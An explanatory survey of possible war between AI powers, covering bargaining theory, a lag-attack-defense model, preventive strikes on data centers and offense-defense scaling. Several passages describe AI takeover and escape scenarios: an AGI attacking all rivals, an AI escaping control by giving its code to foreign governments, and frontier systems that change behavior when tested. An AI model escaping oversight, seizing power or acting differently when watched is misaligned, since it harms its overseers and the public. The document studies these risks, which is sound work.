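# War among several AI powers: likelihood, severity and outcomes

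## What war between AI powers means

A war between AI powers is one in which two or more sides draw much of their strength from advanced artificial intelligence. An AI power is an autonomous AI system, or a state, firm or faction using advanced AI, that can pursue its aims by force. No such war has happened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scholars of international relations have so far written mostly about narrow AI, whose abilities are limited to particular domains.

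Most of the worry about AI powers concerns stronger systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasts made since then give much earlier dates.

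The word "war" also has to be used somewhat more broadly than usual. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* defines it as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of a goal, whoever the parties are. But Goldstein also expects much of the fighting to be digital, over access to crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. This makes it unclear whether some conflicts count as war, such as a campaign of sabotage against data centers, which might do enormous damage but kill few people.

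### Who would be fighting

The simplest case is a state or firm using AI it controls. People choose the aims, and the AI plans operations, runs weapons, breaks into networks or speeds up military research. Rendall and colleagues mostly have this case in mind when they write about the United States and China. A government that feared its rival was about to gain an overwhelming lead might attack first, or a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might escalate into war. None of this requires superintelligence. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, stresses that catastrophic conflict could also break out among human actors with narrow but powerful AI tools. The parties do not have to be great powers either, although nearly all the literature assumes they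 are. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) criticizes that assumption and examines civil wars, proxy wars and non-state groups as possible sources of a larger catastrophe.

AI systems might also fight for goals of their own. The usual reason for expecting this is that power and resources help with almost any aim, so even systems with harmless-sounding objectives could compete for them. Goldstein allows that the party to such a war could be a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union, corporation or government of AIs that differ among themselves. Such a group would need some way to make decisions together. Goldstein sketches how one might develop, starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, followed by common funds, police forces and eventually taxes. Even without a government, AI systems could wage a guerrilla campaign inside an existing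 country.

Goldstein's article is about AI fighting humanity, and not all of it applies to AI fighting AI. One of its arguments is that humans and machines lack the shared landmarks, such as cities and civilians, that human enemies have used to keep wars limited. Two AI systems of similar design might have plenty of such landmarks in common. But the article's condition on relative strength still applies. Goldstein notes that strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is hopelessly weaker, as when people step on anthills. War in the sense that matters here requires sides that can hurt each other.

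Some coalitions could combine AI systems and human hosts. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI trying to escape human control could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) builds a scenario around a similar move. In such a coalition, the government supplies computers, territory and an army, and the AI supplies capability. Their aims may differ, which complicates any peace because a treaty the government signs might not bind the AI.

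An outside observer could have trouble telling these cases apart. The state itself may wrongly believe that it controls its AI. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior when they do, so the state's own tests might not show whether it is in control.

### The vocabulary

Many of the standard terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom uses "multipolar scenario" for a situation in which no single agent takes over the world, and contrasts it with a "singleton", where one does. So in a unipolar outcome one AI power can prevent any rival from challenging it, while in a multipolar outcome two or more AI powers coexist and none can dominate the rest.

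Both terms describe an outcome, and war could come before or after it. A leading power might reach a unipolar outcome by war, or powers that have coexisted for years might start fighting. In a draft paper on polarity, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein focus on war that comes before the outcome. In their model, the first sufficiently powerful AGI has a motive to attack every potential rival as soon as it can, and the outcome depends on whether a rival builds its defenses in time.

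Takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the word for the time between an AGI's creation and the point when it is loose and able to attack or defend itself, so their results about "takeoff" do not carry over directly to Bostrom's sense. Lag is how far behind the leader a rival is in AI development, measured in time. Its importance depends on the speed of takeoff. A rival six months behind is nearly a peer if takeoff lasts twenty years, but may be completely outclassed if it lasts six weeks.

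A lead matters most if it grows into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It is unclear whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States had one in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic weapons. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany and could probably have withstood the loss of a few cities.

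The most obvious obstacle to a decisive advantage today is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a first attack. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Others expect countermeasures to prevent this.

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, at given levels of investment. The idea comes from international relations, and Clifton cites Robert Jervis's 1978 work on it. Modelers often represent the balance with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's investment into its chance or degree of success in a conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's model of ground invasion, which takes the number of troops on each side and calculates how many make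 it across the border.

### Why war is a puzzle

Conflicting goals and powerful weapons do not by themselves explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides don't simply agree on a settlement, since war harms both sides and both know in advance that they would be better off reaching the same final settlement without fighting. Clifton and Goldstein both apply this version of the problem to AI.

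Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any split that gives it more than 50, and B should accept any split that gives it more than 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Both sides are therefore better off with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than with a war.

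Fearon calls this set of settlements the bargaining range. It runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, where *p* is A's chance of victory and *a* and *b* are A's and B's losses from fighting, measured as shares of the prize. Its width is the sum of these losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. But the range is narrow if the losses are small relative to the prize. If the prize were worth 1,000 and each side still lost only 10, A's share would have to fall between 590 and 610, a range of 2% of the total. The prize that people associate with superintelligence, control over the world's future, is very large, but a war over it might also be very destructive, so it is hard to say in the abstract whether the range would be wide or narrow.

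Fearon deliberately leaves irrational leaders out of the argument, along with leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others bear the costs. Clifton cautions that AI systems and their operators may not behave like game theory's rational agents either, particularly if evolution-like training leaves a system with a messy set of rules of thumb. The argument also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post suggested that an AI without a government's aversion to risk might accept even odds of world hegemony or destruction. In Fearon's model that would not be enough to cause a war, because sides that are indifferent to risk still have a bargaining range. The AI would have to prefer the gamble to a guaranteed share of equal expected value.

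Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal, and Fearon considers three possible reasons. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff about them. If B in the example has private reasons to put its own chances at 65%, it will hold out for 55 while A holds out for 50, and together these demands exceed the prize of 100. The second is inability to commit, where a deal would suit both sides now but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. This problem leads to preventive war, which a side starts now because waiting would leave it weaker relative to its rival. The third is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy.

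Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of these, because the parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Clifton, following the political scientist Robert Powell, describes a way of drawing lots that might suit AI powers well. Two sides that trust the same war simulator could run it once and give the whole prize to the simulated winner. In the example, A would win 60% of the time, as in a real war, and neither side would lose the 10 to fighting.

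Private information and commitment look like the more serious problems for AI powers. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that current measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so rivals could easily disagree about who would win. On commitment, Goldstein worries that AI capabilities may jump suddenly, after which the stronger party has little reason to honor old terms.

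### The main variables and the kinds of evidence

The likelihood and severity of such a war depend heavily on takeoff speed, the offense-defense balance and the number of actors. A faster takeoff can shift power more quickly, so promises lose their credibility sooner. The offense-defense balance affects how much a side gains by striking first and how much of its opponent survives to strike back. The effect of the number of actors is more contested. Clifton initially guesses that a single dominant actor would make conflict less likely, at least once its dominance is secure, but doubts that the full analysis is so simple. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one, but concede that persistent warfare among them could reverse that judgment.

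The evidence on all this is indirect. Formal models and strategic arguments can show what follows from assumptions about rivals and technology, but not that the assumptions hold. The history of wars and weapons is evidence about real conflicts, but only conflicts between humans. Other evidence comes from written scenarios and from tabletop exercises, which are facilitated role-plays where people act as governments, firms or AI systems as a scenario unfolds. Some researchers have had language models play the leaders in simulated crises. Forecasters and experts have also estimated the probabilities of some relevant events.

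Goldstein points out that human enemies have often fought each other before and can learn from those wars, whereas a first war involving autonomous AI would have no precedent. A war involving superintelligence would be even harder to predict. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This objection is much weaker for a war between states using AI only somewhat better than today's, where history is probably a better guide.

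## How takeoff speed affects the number of AI powers and their reasons to fight

### From a time lag to a power gap

The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage from a given lead in months. If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *l* months ahead is 2^(*l*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every 12 months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

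This is only an illustration, because capability has no agreed unit and being 64 times as capable does not translate directly into a chance of winning. If each side's chance were proportional to its capability, as in a very simple contest success function, the leader would win about 59% of the time in the slow case and 98% in the fast one. Other functions would give quite different numbers, and a rival's nuclear arsenal might make even a 64-fold lead useless.

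The ratio between two projects' capabilities also stays constant only if growth is steadily exponential. If the growth rate rises, the same lag in time produces a larger ratio. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example of Bostrom's in which takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before the next. Each project takes nine months to go from human level to a "crossover point", after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15.

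In late 2026, leads in frontier AI are short. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In early November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, 5 points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so 5 points is roughly four months of progress. But little more than a week later, on November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Epoch also estimates that the United States leads China by a matter of months. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading labs have stronger ones in-house, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller.

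A four-month lead would make the leader about 1.3 times as capable as its rival if capabilities doubled every year, and 16 times as capable if they doubled every month. Leads like today's would therefore probably leave several nearly equal powers if progress were slow, but could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, unless the lag shrank as progress sped up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect shorter lags if many projects compete, because the projects fill in the gaps between levels of capability, and longer lags if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

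### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the race between a leader's attack and a laggard's defense using four lengths of time. The lag is how long after the leader's takeoff the laggard's begins. Takeoff time is how long takeoff lasts in their narrower sense, which ends once an AGI can plan an attack or a defense. Attack time and defense time are how long it then takes to prepare and carry out the attack or defense.

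If the clock starts with the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after takeoff time + attack time. The laggard's defense is ready after lag + takeoff time + defense time. The leader wins if its attack comes first, and since takeoff time appears on both sides, the condition reduces to:

attack time < lag + defense time

The laggard starts later, so it has to be faster than the leader to defend itself in time. If an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 20 and the lag is 15, the leader still wins, because the defense isn't ready until day 35.

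Nobody knows these durations, which could fall in any of six orders, but a person may have a view about which is likely to be longest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the probabilities below as an example of what someone might believe if they expect the lag to last months and attack and defense to take days, with defense taking about half as long as attack.

| Ordering, longest first | Does the leader win? | Example probability |
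|---|---|---|
| lag, attack, defense | Yes | 0.70 |
| lag, defense, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| defense, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
| defense, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| attack, lag, defense | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| attack, defense, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The leader is certain to win whenever the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time. The four rows where this holds have a total probability of 0.92, which is a lower bound on the chance of a unipolar outcome because the leader also wins some of the remaining cases. For example, if attack takes 10 days and the lag is 6 days, the leader wins if defense takes 5 days but not if it takes 3.

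Giving each duration a probability distribution is more precise. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's two examples, all three durations are normally distributed, with a mean lag of 60 (standard deviation 3), a mean attack time of 6 (1) and a mean defense time of 3 (1). The probability of a unipolar outcome is almost exactly 1. In the other, the mean lag is 15 (3), the mean attack time is 30 (3) and the mean defense time is 3 (1), and the probability falls to about 0.003.

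Both answers are so extreme partly because the standard deviations are so small. Tripling all of them in the second example raises the probability from 0.003 to about 0.18, and our uncertainty about these quantities should be much wider than that. The 0.92 is also not a forecast, because the model converts beliefs about lag, attack and defense into a probability but does little to show which beliefs are right. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will be quicker than defenses, based mostly on cybersecurity, where small investments seem to favor the attacker.

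#### Why takeoff time cancels out

Surprisingly, the length of takeoff makes no difference, but this result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that both AGIs take equally long to complete takeoff. If the laggard could copy the leader's methods and finish takeoff ten days faster, that would have the same effect as cutting its lag by ten days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention another possible difference between AGIs, an "alignment tax" that makes those with human-friendly values slightly less capable than those without.

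The model also assumes that an attack succeeds if and only if the defense is not ready, however capable the two sides have become. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if relative capability affected the odds of success, the shape of takeoff could matter after all, as Bostrom claimed.

The cancellation also depends on the other three durations staying fixed, and a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense would probably change them. In the second example, the lag is 15 days, attack takes 30 and defense takes 3. The laggard survives because the leader needs 30 days and has only 18. If AI sped up planning and research so much that attack and defense took a tenth as long, but the lag was still 15 days, the leader would need 3 days and have 15.3, so it would win easily. If the lag also shrank to a tenth, the laggard would still survive. So speed can matter a great deal in this model, but only by changing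 the lag relative to attack and defense times.

#### When the leader would choose to attack

In the simplest version of the model the leader attacks automatically. A later version has it weigh up the expected results. If *p* is its estimated chance of victory, it attacks when

*p* × (value of victory) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone is worth 50, and a failed attack is worth 40. The leader should attack if it sees more than a one-in-six chance of success. But if retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to −1,000, the leader would need to be more than 95% confident of success, so a leader with the table's 0.92 chance would hold back.

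Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a failed attack would usually be only a little worse for the leader than not attacking, perhaps because of lost trade or some retaliation. They therefore expect leaders almost always to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They expect laggards almost always to defend, because defending takes some resources but a successful attack would destroy the laggard. A small penalty for failure seems plausible for two AGIs fighting over computer networks, but much less so for nuclear-armed states, which could lose several cities if their attack failed.

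The laggard can also attack, but its attack arrives later by the length of the lag, so it succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is less than the leader's defense time. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 6 days, the attack would succeed only if the leader needed more than 21 days to defend itself. Even then the leader might attack first, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the laggard would usually do better to defend.

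An AGI might not know whether it is ahead of its rival. It could be sure that six months separate them but think it equally likely to be ahead or behind. This favors defense, because its attack is less likely to work and it is more likely to need protection. Adding more AGIs has a similar effect. The near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that such uncertainty could be common. The finding that uncertainty favors defense conflicts with the usual idea that uncertainty about relative strength makes war more likely. But that idea concerns uncertainty wrecking negotiations, which the model leaves out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this omission by arguing that a laggard gains nothing by making concessions to a leader who would still profit from attacking afterward. They allow that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word.

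### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the country ahead in AI might be able to grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage without any aggression.

The argument starts from a feedback loop that would begin once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then invest its output in more labor, which would produce more output to invest. Bigger economies would therefore grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) for output at time *t*, where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. Take two economies that exchange neither goods nor technology, with starting outputs of 2 and 1. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would stay twice as large. Under the formula,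 it is 6 times as large when *kt* reaches 0.4 and 51 times as large at 0.49. At 0.5, the larger economy's output becomes infinite, while the smaller one's has only doubled.

Real economies would hit physical limits first. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes the argument harder to apply to a single country. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if all other countries had the same AI and traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output for the argument to work. Davidson thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. (An economy that grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world would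 go from 25% of world output to about 73%, though a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but if output were doubling every year or faster, the leader might soon recover the loss.

Davidson takes the objection about technological diffusion more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. AI seems easy to copy too. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a single graph of how performance rose with computing power, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Also, AGI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies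 would compete to sell AI advice to German manufacturers, and many of the resulting robots would be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort against the interests of the leader's own firms.

Davidson therefore concludes only tentatively that a leader could outgrow the world if it tried hard to block diffusion. This might happen if a small group seized power in the leading country or, more likely, if the US and its allies extended their current chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. Members of such a bloc might hesitate, because after 51% outgrew the other 49%, some members could outgrow the rest of the bloc in the same way. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

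Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, which is a large omission when assessing whether there would be a war. Outgrowing the world would take far longer than a cyberattack and would be very hard to hide. Withholding AI and chips from rivals would also make a bloc's intentions fairly obvious. Another country could therefore start a war even if the leader attacked no one.

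### Why the trailing side might strike first

In the earlier dispute between A and B over a prize worth 100, war was worth 30 to B, and both sides would have preferred a 60–40 split to fighting. But suppose AI is about to raise A's chance of winning from 60% to 98%. B could then expect to gain 2 and lose 10 by fighting, so war would be worth −8 to it. A could break the agreement and take the whole prize, because B would only lose more by resisting. If B expects this and A cannot commit to keeping the agreement, B does better by fighting now.

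Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that takeoff makes this problem worse. States mostly keep their promises because they will have to deal with each other again and can punish cheating. But an actor far enough ahead could prevent any retaliation, so its rival might decide that war was the best option left. Similarly, if a new technology is about to make a disarming nuclear strike possible, the potential victim may want to act before it arrives. Fast change also gives each side more secrets about its own technology and less time to negotiate an unfamiliar settlement. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help but that a temporary pause could backfire if progress afterward was more explosive.

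The Lag-Attack-Defense model mostly leaves out the danger that a state behind in AI will attack the leader during the leader's takeoff. In the model, the laggard cannot attack until it has completed its own takeoff, whereas a real state already has missiles, aircraft and hackers that it could use against the leader's data centers. The length of takeoff matters here because a longer one gives the laggard more time to notice and act.

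Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the argument to the United States and China. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumption, made by advocates of an American race to superintelligence, that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that rivals would then have good reason to attack the American project. An all-out nuclear exchange would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, but the attacker might judge that it could keep the conflict limited, since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centers and chip plants.

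Katzke and Futerman see three ways an American project might escape this risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning the race, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

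If China can steal the leader's work, it can keep up without fighting, but the United States loses its lead. If security measures make theft impossible, force becomes more attractive, and gathering the project into a few well-guarded sites makes a single strike more effective. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, recommend dispersed, hardened data centers with spare capacity to protect against attack.

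Gradual progress would give rivals less urgent reasons to fight. Katzke and Futerman argue that slow gains would spread across borders, so a follower could stay competitive without leading. They add that if a gradual lead did start to become decisive, the losing side would see it early and could intervene. The danger may therefore be greatest when a huge shift in power is clearly coming. If takeoff were so fast that nobody outside the project noticed it, there might be no time for a preventive war.

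#### How likely preventive war is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, is more cautious than Katzke and Futerman's analysis. It develops a framework for judging when states would fight to secure AGI or deny it to others. Clark lists the framework's four main variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first.

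A later version of the work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the absolute probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A plausible reason is that a state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, and might be better able to attack and to limit retaliation.

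Policy analysts are already discussing such attacks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, urges the US government to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, possibly before China had AGI. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The proposal is evidence that some security analysts take preventive attack seriously, though a request for contingency planning is far from a government's decision to attack. Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

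There are good reasons to doubt that leaders would go to war over a rival's AI research. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee in April that China's leaders aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than to build AGI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, but it still predicts that China will watch American projects closely and have the spies to do so.

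Even a leader who believed in the threat would need a workable attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and it is unclear what level of progress should trigger one.

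Rivals would also be unsure how much danger they were in. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an adversary might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gave each of these even odds, conditional on the ones before it, it would put the chance of the outcome it feared at one in eight. It might also expect to catch up eventually. This makes reassurance easier, since the United States would only have to lower the perceived risk rather than remove it.

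But promises of restraint are hard to believe when they matter most. Patell and Guest note that a penalty large enough to keep a government honest today might look trivial next to the gains from world domination. A government's intentions can also change, through elections or the effects of power itself. Keeping AI in private hands may not reassure other countries, because their militaries may assume that the state is behind it. Chinese military researchers concluded that the state was behind Google DeepMind after its program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go.

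Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states have the strategic foresight to act aggressively against a rival that is racing ahead. A reply from AI Frontiers argues that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that their Chinese counterparts probably do too. It adds that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on AI projects or prepare to disrupt them. The reply is persuasive about espionage and sabotage but less so about war, which would need approval from political leaders, who have far more to lose.

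Those leaders could change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Disbelief is therefore a weak safeguard, because it would tend to fade as the threat became real. The practical obstacles to a successful strike and the fear of nuclear retaliation would be more lasting.

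## How attack and defense change as investment and technology grow

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, success depends only on timing, but in most conflicts it also depends on how much each side has invested. Contest success functions describe how investment affects success.

One common function puts the attacker's chance of victory at

*mA* / (*mA* + *D*)

where *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's and *m* is the advantage of offense. If *m* is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's forces to have an even chance. If *m* is 3, it needs only a third as many. Doubling both sides' forces makes no difference here, because the 2s cancel out. Some traditional definitions of the offense-defense balance share this feature. If $3 million of attacking forces is just enough to beat $1 million of defending forces, then $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million.

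Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defense often shifts even when both sides increase their investment equally. For example, if a country can only afford a wall along half of its border, the wall does little good, because invaders can go around it. If the country and its attacker both double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the defender is much more than twice as secure. AI could make such effects more important by multiplying the software and weapons both sides can use. Another copy of a program that searches for software flaws costs very little, and cheap manufacturing might allow enormous numbers of drones.

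### Offense first, defense later

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, an attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so its best strategy is to spread its troops evenly. The attacker picks a few points and sends as many troops to each as can usefully fight there. Defenders have cover, so each one takes out more than one attacker. The attacker's success is the number of troops it has left after destroying the defenders at those points.

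Suppose a defender must guard ten points, each with room for 10,000 troops, and each defending soldier eliminates two attackers. (The ten points and the two-to-one ratio come from Garfinkel and Dafoe.) If both sides have 10,000 troops, the defender can put only 1,000 at each point. The attacker sends all its troops to one point, loses 2,000 and breaks through with 8,000. The table shows the results for larger armies.

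| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Troops that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can strike more points while the defense is still thin. Beyond 30,000 troops a side, further growth helps the defender. At 50,000, no attack gets through, because 5,000 defenders can stop the largest force that fits at any point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They note that a much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also produces it.

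Their software model gives the same pattern. An attacker and a defender independently search a program for undiscovered flaws, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses. Suppose there are 20 flaws and each side finds each flaw with probability *x*. On average, the attacker finds 20*x* flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − *x* of those, which leaves 20*x*(1 − *x*) that the attacker can use. This is 1.8 when *x* is 0.1, 5 when *x* is 0.5, and 1.8 when *x* is 0.9. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

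An average of 1.8 flaws is not very reassuring if one is enough to do terrible damage. When *x* is 0.9, each flaw has a 9% chance of being known only to the attacker, so the chance that the attacker has at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.91^20, or about 85%. When *x* is 0.99, the chance is still about 18%. Better tools therefore give the defender little benefit against an attacker who needs only one flaw, until the defender can find almost all of them.

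Garfinkel and Dafoe explain both results by the same mechanism. Extra investment first lets the attacker exploit gaps, and later lets the defender close them. This explanation holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack, full coverage stops an attack, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

The result might not hold for several reasons. The software model assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers might add flaws as fast as defenders find them. Flaws the defender knows about might stay open because nobody installs the patches. The two sides' abilities might also grow at different rates. If the attacker finds 90% of the 20 flaws and the defender only 30%, the attacker has 12.6 flaws that the defender missed, more than twice the worst figure with equal tools. If the percentages are reversed, it has 0.6.

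Two sides with similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders because a flaw that both sides know about is no use to the attacker. If both sides always found the same flaws, the attacker would gain nothing even at low levels of investment.

### Why an even balance may be worst

Many scholars have argued that a shift toward offense makes states more fearful, more heavily armed and quicker to attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, agree that states are best off when defense has a strong advantage. But they conclude that states can be better off when offense has a strong advantage than when the two are evenly balanced.

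In their model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. Arms are useful only for war and deterrence. If there is peace, the states split whatever they are disputing and face the same choices again in the next period. If there is war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes its territory and never has to buy arms again.

The chance of victory follows the formula with *m* above, so an attacker facing an equal army wins with probability *m*/(*m* + 1). If *m* is 1/3, the probability is only 25%, and fairly small armies are enough to deter an attack. As *m* rises, deterrence requires larger and more expensive armies. Eventually no affordable army is large enough, and war is the only equilibrium.

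If offense already has the advantage, making it stronger still reduces the cost of war in two ways. Extra arms become less useful, because attacking matters more than having the bigger army. When *m* is 1, an attacker that adds 10% to an army equal to its rival's raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 52.4%. When *m* is 9, it raises it only from 90% to about 90.8%. Wars also get shorter. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each with a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. The expected number of operations is then (*m* + 1)/*m*, which is 4 when *m* is 1/3, 2 when *m* is 1 and about 1.1 when *m* is 9. (The paper's final formula for the cost of war is upside down, but its earlier steps imply this one.)

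Outcomes are worst when neither attack nor defense has a strong advantage, because peace then requires heavy spending on arms and any war is large and long. States can keep the peace with little such spending if defense is much stronger. If attack is much stronger, they fight a quick war, after which the winner has no rival to arm against.

This measure of welfare is an odd one to apply to AI powers because it adds up both states' payoffs, so it can rise even when one of them no longer exists. The quick, decisive war at the far end of the U also produces a unipolar outcome by force, which is what many people fear most from advanced AI. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation could entrench a bad regime and that their model leaves out a nuclear war's effects on other countries. They also warn that leaders have often expected quick victories and got years of attrition instead.

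The result no longer holds if war is so destructive that even a certain victory isn't worth having. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition, and think nuclear weapons may make it true for much of the world today. While this condition is met, new AI weapons don't make an attack worthwhile, no matter how much they favor offense. So it matters a great deal whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

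### Cyberattacks

The most evidence so far comes from cyberattacks. AI has clearly made it easier to find software flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. By themselves, more disclosures could help defenders, who can only fix the flaws they know about.

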